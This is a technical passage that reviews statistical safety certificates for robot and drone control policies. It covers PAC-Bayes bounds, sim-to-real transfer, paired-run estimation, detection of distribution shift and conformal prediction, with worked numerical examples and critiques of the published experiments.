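which measures how far an observed rate p is from a true rate q. For any fixed policy w and at least eight environments, the average of exp(N·kl(Ĉ(w)‖C(w))) over all possible data sets is at most 2√N. The prior is fixed before the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from P₀. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

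E_(w∼P₀)[ exp(N·kl(Ĉ(w)‖C(w))) ] ≤ 2√N/δ.

P does not appear in this statement, so no choice of P can make it false. The last ingredient is an inequality that holds for any function f and any distribution P:

E_P[f(w)] ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + ln E_P₀[exp(f(w))].

Setting f(w) = N·kl(Ĉ(w)‖C(w)), and using the fact that kl is convex, one gets

kl( C_S(P) ‖ C(P) ) ≤ ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N.

The square-root formula is a simpler, looser version of this result. Majumdar and colleagues train with the square-root formula but report the tighter bound, computed numerically as the largest possible C(P). The difference is large when failures are rare. In the example with 1,000 environments, a 5% training failure rate gives a bound of 13.3% with the square-root formula and 9.5% with the tighter version.

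PAC-Bayes bounds tolerate much larger changes of policy than Kobilarov's bound. If one gain's mean moves by m standard deviations and the spread stays the same, the KL divergence is m²/2 and enters the PAC-Bayes bound under a square root. Kobilarov's bound contains the exponential of the Rényi divergence, which is m². A KL divergence of 5 corresponds to a move of about 3.2 standard deviations, which makes the second moment of the importance weights about 22,000. Kobilarov's method then gives no useful bound from 1,000 old runs.

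PAC-Bayes Control reuses environments, while Kobilarov's method reuses runs. Computing C_S(P) means running the new policies in every saved environment, which is easy in a simulator. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it may also be feasible on hardware for tasks such as grasping, where failures are not dangerous. But PAC-Bayes Control cannot predict how often a new policy will crash before that policy has run, which is the purpose of Kobilarov's bound.

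For the simulated point robot, a PAC-Bayes bound would work well. The software could save 2,000 combinations of start, goal and disturbances, and replay them with every new policy. With a KL divergence of 5, the standard deviations of all three gains could shrink to a quarter of their old values while each mean moves by about 1.2 old standard deviations. If policies drawn from the final distribution collide in 4% of the replays, the bound on the collision rate is 6.6% at 95% confidence, and the team may use all 2,000 environments for training.

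The table compares the smallest possible bounds at 95% confidence when 2,000 runs or environments produce no failures. The first three rows assume that the policy distribution has barely changed.

| Method | What it requires | Smallest bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kobilarov's bound, policy chosen with the same runs | Nothing further, but the 95% lacks a proof | 5.5% |
| Kobilarov's bound, half of each round kept out of training | 1,000 runs that never influence the policy | 7.7% |
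| Kobilarov's bound, preset list of 10,000 combinations | A list written before the first run | 11.0% |
| PAC-Bayes bound with a KL divergence of 5 | A prior, and new policies run in the saved environments | 0.6% |
| Exact binomial bound | 2,000 fresh runs of the finished policy | 0.15% |

### PAC-Bayes Control in simulation

Majumdar and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest object along 20 rays. The controller steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances, so close obstacles affect the steering most. A run lasts five seconds and fails if the vehicle hits anything.

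The researchers defined 50 versions of the controller with different weights and gave each an equal prior probability. Training then found the probabilities that minimise the bound. This is a convex optimisation problem when the set of policies is finite, so a computer can find the best solution. They set the confidence level to 99% and estimated the true failure rate from 100,000 other environments.

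| Training environments | Certified failure rate, at most | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More environments tightened the certificate but hardly improved the driving. Training on 100 environments already produced a good mixture of the 50 controllers, and the other 9,900 environments mainly helped to prove that it was good.

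The certificate for 1,000 environments is only slightly worse than one from fresh data. If a finished policy failed in 88 of 1,000 fresh environments, the exact binomial bound would be 11.1% at 99% confidence, compared with 12.1% here. But each simulated run took about a hundredth of a second, so testing in fresh environments would have taken little time. The 100,000 environments used to measure the failure rate would have supported a certificate of about 9.0%. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when environments are scarce, such as when they are scans of real buildings.

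The researchers also trained a more flexible controller with ten adjustable weights and a Gaussian policy distribution. When trained on 100 environments, it failed in about 7.5% of new ones, compared with 8.7% for the 50-controller version, but its certificate was worse, at 22.4% instead of 17.8%. Nobody can calculate the average cost of a Gaussian distribution over policies exactly, so the researchers estimated it from 30,000 sampled policies and set aside a tenth of the 1% error probability for error in the estimate.

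A test on a simulated robot arm provides some evidence that minimising a bound improves the policy itself. The arm had to pick up objects using a neural network that took depth-camera images as input. Training on 2,000 objects gave a certified success rate of at least 70.6% at 99% confidence, and the arm picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. A network of the same design, trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty, succeeded with about 78.0%. The penalty seems to have reduced overfitting, although the gain is modest.

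All these certificates assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for distributions within a chosen KL divergence of the original one. In their test, the average obstacle radius was 11 centimetres larger in the new environments. With 5,000 training environments, the certified failure rate was 19.7% and the measured rate in the new environments was 8.2%. Even with unlimited training environments, the certified rate for this amount of change could not have been much below 17%.

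The researchers could calculate the divergence because they had created both distributions. Someone who sends a robot into an unfamiliar forest doesn't know the divergence, and a certificate based on a guess would depend on that guess. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) handles disturbances to the robot's motion differently. Its planner switches between prepared manoeuvres, each with a *funnel*, a region that contains every path the robot could take under disturbances within a set range. A run counts as successful only if the whole funnel meets the requirements. The PAC-Bayes bound then gives a statistical guarantee for new environments that holds for any disturbance within the range.

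### Twenty flights with a small drone

Majumdar and colleagues also tested a policy on the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and can fly like an aeroplane. They measured how the drone responds to steering commands, built a simple model from the data, and trained the policy in 1,000 simulated obstacle environments. The prior gave equal probability to 100 versions of the steering rule. At 99% confidence, the certified success rate in new environments was 88.6%.

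The physical drone then flew at two metres per second through a netted area of 7 by 18 metres containing large cylinders. A flight succeeded if the drone avoided the cylinders and the net for five seconds and landed safely. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, in obstacle layouts it had not encountered in training.

Two failures in 20 flights are consistent with the certificate, which permits a failure rate of up to 11.4%, but 20 flights are too few to confirm it. On their own, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 28%. A drone that fails in a quarter of its flights would still have two or fewer failures in 20 flights about 9% of the time.

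The drone also had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground used their positions to calculate what a depth sensor with 40 rays would have measured. The flights therefore tested the simulated model of the drone's motion under real conditions, but not the effect of real sensor errors.

The certificate also covers a random choice among policies. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed policy may be preferable when safety is critical, but they leave converting the random choice into a single policy to future work. Fresh runs of one chosen policy would avoid the problem, as with the point robot.

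### Accepting a policy only after fresh trajectories

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* provides both a certificate that remains valid for policies chosen with the same data and a separate test on fresh runs. It covers decision problems with finitely many states and actions, where costs add up over time and the policy must keep the total below a set budget with a required probability.

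The reusable certificate is calculated from individual transitions rather than complete runs. For each state-action pair, the algorithm samples random next states and calculates which transition probabilities are consistent with them. It then works backwards from the end of a run, assuming the worst of these probabilities at each step, to get an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget. If the true probabilities lie within the calculated limits, the bound holds for every policy at once. The algorithm can therefore search for the best policy afterwards without invalidating the certificate.

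The paper tests this method on a simulated power network with a battery, where the probability of too much overload must not exceed 15%. With 1,500 samples for every combination of state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in all 60.

This approach would be difficult to use for a flying robot. Even for the point robot on a flat floor, dividing two position and two velocity coordinates into 20 levels each gives 160,000 states. With nine possible accelerations, sampling each pairing of state and acceleration 1,500 times would take about 2.2 billion simulated steps. The method also requires a known limit on how many next states can follow each action, and Gaussian disturbances have no such limit.

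The paper's other algorithm learns from complete runs and is closer to how engineers train robots. It adjusts a policy to increase its reward while keeping the estimated probability of exceeding the budget below a tightened limit. Training itself gives no safety guarantee, so the algorithm then tests the resulting policy on new runs. It accepts the policy if the observed failure rate is far enough below the limit and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED".

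For one safety requirement, a margin ρ and an error probability ζ, the number of validation runs is

2 ln(2/ζ) / ρ², rounded up.

The algorithm accepts the policy if its observed failure rate is at least ρ/2 below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, ρ is 2 percentage points and ζ is 0.05. The algorithm then needs 18,445 runs and accepts the policy if at most 4% of them fail. With 95% confidence, an accepted policy meets the 5% limit, and a policy with a true failure rate of 3% or less is accepted.

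A robotics team could reduce this number considerably by using an exact binomial test instead of the formula, which comes from a Hoeffding-type inequality. The test could distinguish failure rates of 3% and 5% with similar reliability in about 1,500 runs.

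## Moving a certificate from simulation to the physical vehicle

A statistical bound applies to the process that produced the runs, so a bound computed from simulator runs limits the failure rate of the simulated vehicle. Suppose a drone never crashes in simulation but crashes in 5% of real flights because the simulator leaves out the gusts around buildings. After a million simulated runs without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 0.0003%, which is correct for the simulated drone but far below the real drone's crash rate. More simulated runs would only reduce the uncertainty about the simulated crash rate. A higher confidence level wouldn't help either, because it accounts only for unlucky samples, not for errors in the simulator.

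### Adding an allowance for the gap

The simplest correction is to assume a limit on how much worse the real vehicle can be. Let q_sim and q_real be the failure probabilities in simulation and reality, and let q̄_sim be the upper bound computed from simulated runs. If q_real is at most q_sim + Δ, then with confidence 1 − δ

q_real ≤ q̄_sim + Δ.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, attribute this approach to Vincent and colleagues. They point out that the certificate is valid only if the assumed gap is large enough, but that choosing a cautiously large gap directly loosens the bound. If the assumed gap Δ is 3 percentage points, the bound cannot fall below 3%, however many simulated runs are done.

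Using Δ saves real runs only if Δ comes from something other than full runs of the policy on the real vehicle, such as data from earlier policies on the same vehicle or a comparison of single time steps. If the policy hardly ever fails in simulation, using full runs to show that the real failure rate is at most one percentage point higher takes about 299 real runs without a failure. Those runs would certify a failure rate of at most 1% without the simulator.

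Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the gap between simulation and hardware over single time steps. In each trial, they put the robot in a random state, give it a random command, and measure how far its next state is from the model's prediction. They take the largest discrepancy in N trials as the gap. By the same formula as for clean records, they have confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new trial exceeds this gap with probability at most ε. They ran 600 trials on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots at Georgia Tech, which gives ε = 0.5% at 95% confidence. They ran 100 trials on a four-legged robot, which gives ε = 3% at the same confidence.

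They then added random disturbances, up to the size of the gap, to a simple model of each robot. They tried at least ten sets of controllers in simulation until one had a certified success rate of 99% at 95% confidence. The chosen controllers completed all 40 further runs on the physical Robotarium robots and all 10 on the physical four-legged robot. These runs alone show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rates are at most 7.2% and 26%, respectively.

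The certificate for the simulated robot does not carry over to whole runs of the real one, because the measured gap covers one step at a time. A simulated scenario lasted up to 200 steps. If each step may exceed the gap with probability 0.5%, the probabilities add up to 100% over 200 steps, which leaves no guarantee for a run of that length. The researchers also chose the distribution of states in the trials, and a controller may spend its time in other states.

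Errors of the same size can have very different effects because random errors partly cancel, while a constant error accumulates. If the controller makes no corrections, 200 uniformly random errors along one axis typically add up to about 8 times the largest single error. A constant error of that size adds up to 200 times that size.

A single number for the simulation gap also has to be large enough to cover the states where the gap is largest. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces that number with a function of the state and the command, which can be small where the model is accurate. But the gap in that work is between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so the work doesn't cover the transfer to hardware.

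### A test on a real car

In 2019, Sheckells and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran the first direct test in this line of work. They tried to make the simulator match the vehicle, including its randomness, rather than estimate the gap between them. They drove their one-fifth scale off-road car by hand for about 30 minutes on artificial turf, recording its motion and the commands it received. They took care to cover the speeds and steering angles that the task would need.

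They then fitted two neural networks to the data. One predicts the average rate of change of the car's state, and the other predicts how much the true rate varies around that average. For a single quantity with observed rate y, predicted average f and predicted standard deviation g, the fit minimises the sum over all data points of

½ ((y − f)/g)² + ln g.

The first term is large when an error is large compared with the predicted noise. The second term stops the network from predicting very large noise everywhere. The simulator draws a random rate of change from this model at every time step. In the fitted model, the car's position was noisier at high speeds and sharp steering angles.

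The car had to follow an oval track of 22 by 14 metres at a target speed of 6.5 metres per second. At the start of each episode, the software placed one virtual obstacle 8 metres ahead of the car, at a random sideways position and with a random radius between 0.3 and 1 metre. The episode ended after seven seconds or when the car touched the obstacle. The researchers trained the policy in simulation with PROPS, which minimises the bound, for 260 rounds of 50 runs at a confidence level of 95%.

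For comparison, they trained two more policies on a standard car model without skidding. One version of the model had no noise, and the other had noise whose strength they chose by trying policies on the real car. They then ran each of the three policies on the car for 200 episodes.

| Model used in training | Average distance from the track's centre | Average speed | Did the simulated bounds hold on the car? |
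|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no noise | 1.8 m | 3.7 m/s | No |
| Simple, tuned noise | 1.4 m | 4.5 m/s | No |
| Learned from data | 1.4 m | 4.7 m/s | Yes, for cost and collisions |

The failures are informative because all three policies came from the same training method at the same confidence level. The simple model with tuned noise benefited from tests on the real car, but its guarantee still did not transfer. A bound requires the simulation to match the distribution of the car's errors, and tuning noise until a policy drives well evidently does not ensure this. Sheckells and colleagues expect guarantees to transfer only if the simulated dynamics match the vehicle's. They leave to future work how to derive the possible difference in performance from errors in the model.

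Two hundred episodes are enough to show that a bound is badly wrong, but often too few to confirm a good one. Suppose the simulated bound on the collision probability is 5%. Four or fewer collisions in 200 real episodes would confirm the bound at 95% confidence, and 16 or more would contradict it at the same level. Anything from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive. A policy with a true collision rate of 3% satisfies the bound, yet it would have four or fewer collisions only 28% of the time. Sheckells and colleagues compared the observed averages directly with the bounds, without accounting for this chance variation.

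The collision bounds that Sheckells and colleagues plot also seem too low for the number of runs. The highest mark on the chart's axis is 7%, but PROPS used a window of 20 rounds, or 1,000 runs, for which Kobilarov's bound cannot go below 7.7% at 95% confidence. The plotted bounds appear to come from more runs or from a different calculation, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

The 200 episodes amount to at most 23 minutes of driving per policy, with one car. Each episode began in the state where the previous one ended, so the episodes were not fully independent. Because the obstacles were virtual, the test did not include obstacle-sensor errors. The test is good evidence that 30 minutes of data can describe this car's motion well enough for this task, but weak evidence about other surfaces, worn tyres or a second car.

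Sefati and colleagues used the same kind of vehicle and the same type of learned dynamics model, but added perception. A neural network detected pedestrians in camera images and estimated the uncertainty of each detection. On the real track, the detections were nearly perfect, so the researchers replaced the estimated uncertainty with artificial uncertainty regions measuring 1 to 2 metres along each axis.

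Each of the two policies completed ten real episodes without a failure. That is enough to support a failure bound of only 26%, and too few to show which policy is safer. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes, as the simpler one did in simulation, would complete ten without a failure 60% of the time.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A team can also correct the simulator's errors statistically, using *paired runs*: it runs the policy in a real scene and in a simulated copy of the same scene. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw n + N scenes at random and simulate all of them, but run the real robot in only n. If Yᵢ is the real score in scene i and Sᵢ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1, their estimate of the average real score is

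(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ Sⱼ,

where the first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers all simulated scenes. Suppose the policy averages 0.70 in simulation, and in the pairs its real score is on average 0.12 lower than its simulated one. The estimate is then 0.58. On average, the correction removes the simulator's bias completely, however large it is. This approach is known as *prediction-powered inference*, and statisticians developed it to combine many machine predictions with a few reliable measurements.

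The benefit depends on how much the differences Yᵢ − Sᵢ vary. If the simulator is always too optimistic by exactly 0.12, a few pairs are enough to show this, and the team can do the rest of the work in simulation. If the simulator is right on average but wrong about individual scenes, the differences vary more than the real scores do, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues tested both situations with a robot arm that picks up objects. For one policy, they used 60 real objects, each from five starting positions, and up to 700 additional simulated objects. The paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide with real runs alone and 0.160 wide with simulation added. Using the simulator saved over 25% of the real trials needed for the narrower interval. For another policy, with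 a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When they restricted that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. Adding more simulated objects also stopped helping after a few hundred, because the 60 pairs then limited the precision.

The theorem guarantees the confidence level for any number of runs if all scenes come from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from an online collection and the real ones were mostly toy kitchen items.

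Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a coefficient, so that the estimate can rely on a poor simulator less. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and the best coefficient, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25% and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

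Researchers at NVIDIA reconstructed real driving scenes in a simulator and compared the distance to the nearest vehicle in the real and simulated versions. The correlation at intersections was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated scenes to 138 real ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real scenes alone. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation hardly reduced the estimate's variance. A learned mapping from simulated to real scores raised the correlation to 0.62, but fitting it used a quarter of the 200 real-simulated pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

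Luo and colleagues compute their intervals from an estimated variance or a normal approximation. Badithela and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees the stated confidence with few samples. Luo and colleagues also note that an estimate of average performance may miss rare dangerous events.

Engineers increasingly replace physics simulators with learned video models, which generate camera images in response to a robot's actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that such models need validation against paired real outcomes. Errors can come from both the generated video and the software that judges whether the robot succeeded. One study in the survey used more than 1,600 real trials to check a video model's predictions for eight versions of a policy.

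Chen and Weng avoid pairing altogether and use simulators only to choose bets on real runs. Their method keeps a running total, as sequential tests do, for every possible average score μ and updates it after each real score y:

M_new = (1 + λ(y − μ)) · M_old.

As in those tests, the guarantee holds for any stake λ set before the result is known. A total of 20 rules out that value of μ at 95% confidence, and the remaining values form the certificate.

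The simulators determine λ. Each one predicts an average and a variance, and the method gives more weight to those whose predictions have matched the real results so far. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, so the certificate stays wide, but it remains valid. In Chen and Weng's experiments, which included real robot tests, the certificates were on average 52% narrower than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real samples.

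These gains do not extend to a policy that never fails in its real runs. For paired runs, it always holds that

q_real ≤ q_sim + Pr[the real run fails and its simulated copy does not].

A team can measure the last term and use it as Δ. If 299 pairs contain no real failure that was absent in simulation, the term is at most 1% at 95% confidence. But if none of the real runs failed, they already show, without the simulator, that the real failure rate is at most 1% at the same confidence. Pairing helps when real failures occur and the simulator reproduces them. Suppose 10 of the 299 real runs fail, all 10 also fail in simulation, and a very large number of simulated runs puts the simulated failure rate at 3.3%. The combined bound is then about 4.3%, compared with 5.6% from the real runs alone.

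The betting method has the same limit. The stake is restricted because the total must stay positive, so a failure-free run can multiply the total for a failure rate μ by at most 1/(1 − μ). Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes at least 299 failure-free runs, the same number that the exact binomial bound requires, however good the simulators are.

### Covering every disturbance within a set

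A team can guarantee performance for all disturbances up to a chosen size instead of matching the real ones. The planner in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* does this by keeping the vehicle inside the funnels of its prepared manoeuvres. A manoeuvre can follow another only if the entrance of its funnel contains the whole exit of the previous funnel, so the vehicle stays within the chain of funnels for the entire run. If the chain touches no obstacle, no disturbance up to the chosen size can cause a collision.

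Any path the real vehicle takes inside the chain has a cost no higher than the chain's, so a PAC-Bayes bound on the chain's expected cost also bounds the vehicle's expected cost.

In simulation, a car drove through traffic on a five-lane road using three manoeuvres: keep the lane, move left or move right. A disturbance could change the car's sideways velocity by up to one metre per second. The researchers evaluated 40 policies in 4,000 environments and computed bounds at 99% confidence. They repeated the training with ordinary paths instead of funnels.

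| Planner | Bound on cost | Cost without disturbances | Cost with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Car, without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Without funnels, the bound held in the training conditions but failed once disturbances appeared. Adding funnels made it hold in both conditions, for the car and for a drone flying between 50 cylinders.

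The percentages refer to average cost, where the cost of a run is the share of planned manoeuvres that the vehicle does not complete before a collision. The paper interprets them as the share of environments in which the vehicle fails, but they are not collision probabilities. A car that crashes after eight of its ten manoeuvres has a cost of only 20%, so an average cost of 16% is compatible with a much higher collision rate. To certify a collision rate, the team would have to give every run with a collision a cost of 1.

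The guarantee also has a gap, which the researchers acknowledge. A disturbance that moves the vehicle slightly changes its sensor readings, so the planner may choose a different manoeuvre from the one it chose in training. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that the funnels keep this effect small.

The remaining difficulty in using the certificate on a physical vehicle is choosing the limit on disturbances. In the drone simulation, the disturbing acceleration was at most 0.1 m/s² along each axis, only about 1% of gravity. A larger limit makes the funnels wider, so fewer chains fit between the obstacles and the bound gets worse. Nobody can prove from data alone that real disturbances never exceed the limit. Measurements like those of Akella and colleagues can only show that they rarely do, and the small probability that they do has to be added to the bound.

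### When conditions change after deployment

Even a certificate based on real runs applies only while the vehicle operates in the conditions of those runs. Suppose a drone crashes in 0.4% of flights on calm days and 30% on windy days. If 2% of its test flights are on windy days, its overall crash rate is about 1%. If it then moves to a coast where 20% of its flights are on windy days, the rate rises to 6.3%, although neither the drone nor its policy has changed. Worn propellers, a heavier payload or a software update can also make the evidence out of date.

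Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use the certificate to detect when conditions are worse than in training. They train a policy with a guaranteed upper bound on its expected cost, record its costs after deployment, and calculate how likely such high costs would be if conditions were no worse than in training. If this probability is below a chosen level, the detector reports a change. That level limits the rate of false alarms. The detector can also report that conditions are no worse than before, or that the data are insufficient.

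For this they need a guarantee for a single policy, because a deployed robot cannot try many policies in each new environment. They therefore use a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that holds for one policy drawn from the trained distribution:

C(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √( (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of training environments. This also solves the problem that Majumdar and colleagues left open, at the price of a looser bound. With 1,000 environments, 99% confidence and a shift of the policy distribution that has a KL divergence of 5, the margin is 12.3 percentage points instead of 8.3.

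The researchers tested the detector on a drone flying in new wind conditions and among denser obstacles, and on a robot arm grasping unfamiliar objects. They report that a few trials were enough to detect the changes.

Small increases in the failure rate take much longer to detect than large ones. Suppose a certificate limits the failure rate to 5%, and an operator checks the next 20 runs. If the certificate still applies, the chance of four or more failures is at most 1.6%, so the operator can reasonably set an alarm at four. This alarm goes off 89% of the time if the failure rate has risen to 30%, but only 13% of the time if it has risen to 10%. Repeating the check after every batch also produces more false alarms, unless the operator uses a sequential test that accounts for the repetition.

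An alarm based on crashes goes off only after a vehicle has crashed, but a graded cost can give an earlier warning. Farid and colleagues mention that a drone with a depth sensor can record its smallest distance to an obstacle in each run, and this distance may shrink well before the first collision.

The detector responds only to changes that raise the cost, so the drone can keep flying if, for example, the walls have a new colour that doesn't affect the policy. But the detector will miss a change that makes most runs easier and a few much more dangerous if the average cost stays the same or falls. Operators can reduce this risk by monitoring collisions separately from average cost. Farid and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by switching to a very cautious policy or stopping operations. The old certificate no longer applies, and a new one requires runs in the new conditions.

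## Certifying a drone controller before flight

After the point robot, Kobilarov applied his bound to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. All the flights took place in simulation.

### The 2015 quadrotor study

The simulated vehicle is an AscTec Pelican, a small research quadrotor, and its model comes from experiments with the real one. The state has 12 dimensions, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. The controller sets the total lift F and three torques. The vehicle's acceleration p̈ follows from

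m·p̈ = F·Re₃ + m·g + δ_w,

where m is the mass, g is gravity, δ_w is a random force, and Re₃ is the direction in which the rotors push. Since the lift acts only in that direction, the vehicle has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. It therefore reacts to an obstacle more slowly than the point robot, which can accelerate in any direction at once.

The random force represents wind gusts and the disturbed air near walls. Each of its three components has a standard deviation of 3 newtons. On a vehicle of about 1 kg, a 3-newton force causes an acceleration of 3 m/s², almost a third of gravity. If the force lasted a second and the controller did nothing, it would move the vehicle by 1.5 metres. If it instead changed at random every hundredth of a second, the pushes would mostly cancel, and the typical displacement after a second would be 17 centimetres. Kobilarov does not say how long each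 random force lasts, so it is hard to judge how severe this wind is.

The control software has three parts. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, produces intermediate points between the start and the goal. A feedback controller flies from point to point, with a slow loop for position and a fast loop for tilt. A third part steers away from obstacles, because the vehicle won't follow the planned route exactly. The policy distribution is a Gaussian over the controller's gains. The most sensitive gains are k_p, k_d and k_o, which have the same roles as in the point robot.

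Training proceeds in rounds of 200 runs and penalizes both flight time and control effort. Each 95% confidence bound uses the latest five rounds, or 1,000 runs.

In the first scenario, the quadrotor flies to a fixed goal through a cluttered virtual environment at an average of 20 metres per second. Under the initial policy, more than half of the runs end in a collision. After a few rounds of training, the collision probability is around 15% according to the paper's text, but less than 10% according to the caption of the figure for the same experiment. Kobilarov does not explain the difference.

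If the text gives the correct estimate, the figure in the caption cannot be the certified bound. With 1,000 runs, the smallest possible bound is 7.7%, and the bound is at least 7.7 percentage points higher than any estimate above zero. An estimate of 15% therefore means a bound of at least 22.7%, and an estimate of 10% means at least 17.7%. If a team froze the policy and saw 150 collisions in 1,000 new runs, the exact binomial bound would be about 17%.

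Kobilarov calls the bound "still too high to be practical" and says he only wanted to illustrate how it behaves. At a collision rate of 15%, a drone has an 80% chance of at least one collision in ten flights. He expects more samples to tighten the bound, but it cannot fall below the policy's actual collision rate. He also suspects his controller is unsuitable for flying this fast through such tight spaces, which seems to be the larger problem.

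The second scenario uses a map of a university campus. The quadrotor must stay below 100 feet (about 30 metres) and may not fly over buildings. Each run has a new random goal along the northern edge, which requires no change to the formula because the goal is one more random quantity in a run. Collisions are less frequent than in the first scenario because there is more open space, though the text gives no percentage.

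### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer found a starting collision rate of 50% very high and asked for evidence that hand-picked gains could not do better. Kobilarov replied that the initial gains give stable flight when there are no disturbances and the obstacles are convex. He wanted to show that complex obstacles and strong disturbances cause many collisions with these gains, so the policy has to adapt. His reply did not include the evidence the reviewer asked for. An engineer might have reached 15% with an afternoon of manual tuning, so the improvement from 50% does not show much about how well the training worked. The bound does not depend on how good the initial policy was.

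Another reviewer asked for a comparison with ordinary policy learning, which minimises expected cost instead of a bound. Kobilarov promised to add one for the quadrotor, but the published paper does not contain it. The quadrotor's training did not minimise the bound, although the reviewer seems to have assumed it did. The study therefore provides no evidence that training on a bound makes a drone safer.

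### Perfect measurements and a complete map

Kobilarov assumes for simplicity that the simulated quadrotor's state is measured perfectly, apart from an error in its estimated starting position, and writes that the approach does not require perfect measurements. This is correct in principle, because the bound uses only the results of runs, and each run could include a simulated camera. But the simulator would then have to reproduce the camera's errors as accurately as the vehicle's motion.

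The route planner also needs a map of the obstacles before take-off. A quadrotor that brakes at 1 g needs about 20 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so without a map it would have to detect every obstacle from at least that distance. It could not safely fly that fast in fog or around a corner.

No real quadrotor flew with the trained policy, so the study did not check the 3-newton force model or the simulated collision rate against real flights.

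### Planning from depth images

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) certified a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor flies without a map through a tunnel of randomly placed cylinders, using only a depth image, in which each pixel gives the distance to the nearest surface.

The quadrotor chooses among 25 *motion primitives*, which are short manoeuvres computed in advance. Each follows a smooth curve to a different point ahead, and the end points form a five-by-five grid in the camera image. The planner scores each manoeuvre by adding two numbers. The first is the average depth in the grid cell where the manoeuvre ends, which favours open space. The second comes from a neural network that processes the whole image, because a manoeuvre can pass close to an obstacle on its way to a clear end point. The quadrotor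 flies the manoeuvre with the highest score, takes a new image and chooses again.

The network has 13,943 parameters, far too many for reweighting old runs. A PAC-Bayes bound over all the parameters could also become useless, because the KL divergence adds up over them. To avoid this, Veer and Majumdar first use 480 environments to train a distribution over networks, and draw 50 networks from it. They fix this list of 50, give each network the same prior probability, and use up to 4,000 other environments to find the mixture with the lowest bound.

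The KL divergence between any mixture of 50 networks and the equally weighted mixture is at most ln 50, or about 3.9, however large the networks are. With 4,000 environments and 99% confidence, even this maximum adds only 4.1 percentage points to the average training cost. Most of the training happens on the first group of environments, and the second is used mainly to certify the result.

The certificates below have 99% confidence. The researchers estimated the true cost in 5,000 further environments.

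| Environments used for the bound | Certified average cost, at most | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% |

Veer and Majumdar interpret the last row as a guarantee that the quadrotor gets through 78.45% of new obstacle courses on average. This is too generous if getting through means not colliding. A run that ends in a collision has a cost equal to the fraction of its 12 seconds that was left, so, as with the funnel planner, the average cost is not a collision rate. If crashes happened halfway through on average, a cost of 18.4% would mean that about 37% of runs end in a collision.

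Veer and Majumdar note that the certificate does not cover, for example, wind gusts missing from the training data. They planned flights with the Parrot Swing, the same small drone that Majumdar and colleagues flew, again with depth images computed from motion-capture data.

### Conformal prediction

A team can also handle perception separately from the rest of the policy, by measuring how wrong the sensors tend to be and keeping that much extra distance from obstacles. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing this margin. It needs n calibration examples with known true answers, which the team did not use to train the perception system. For each example, the team computes an error, such as the amount by which the system overestimates the distance to a wall. To cover a new error with probability at least 1 − ε, the margin has to be the k-th smallest of the n errors, where

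k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), or more if there are ties. The argument does not depend on how the errors are distributed or on how good the perception system is, although a poor system gets a wide margin.

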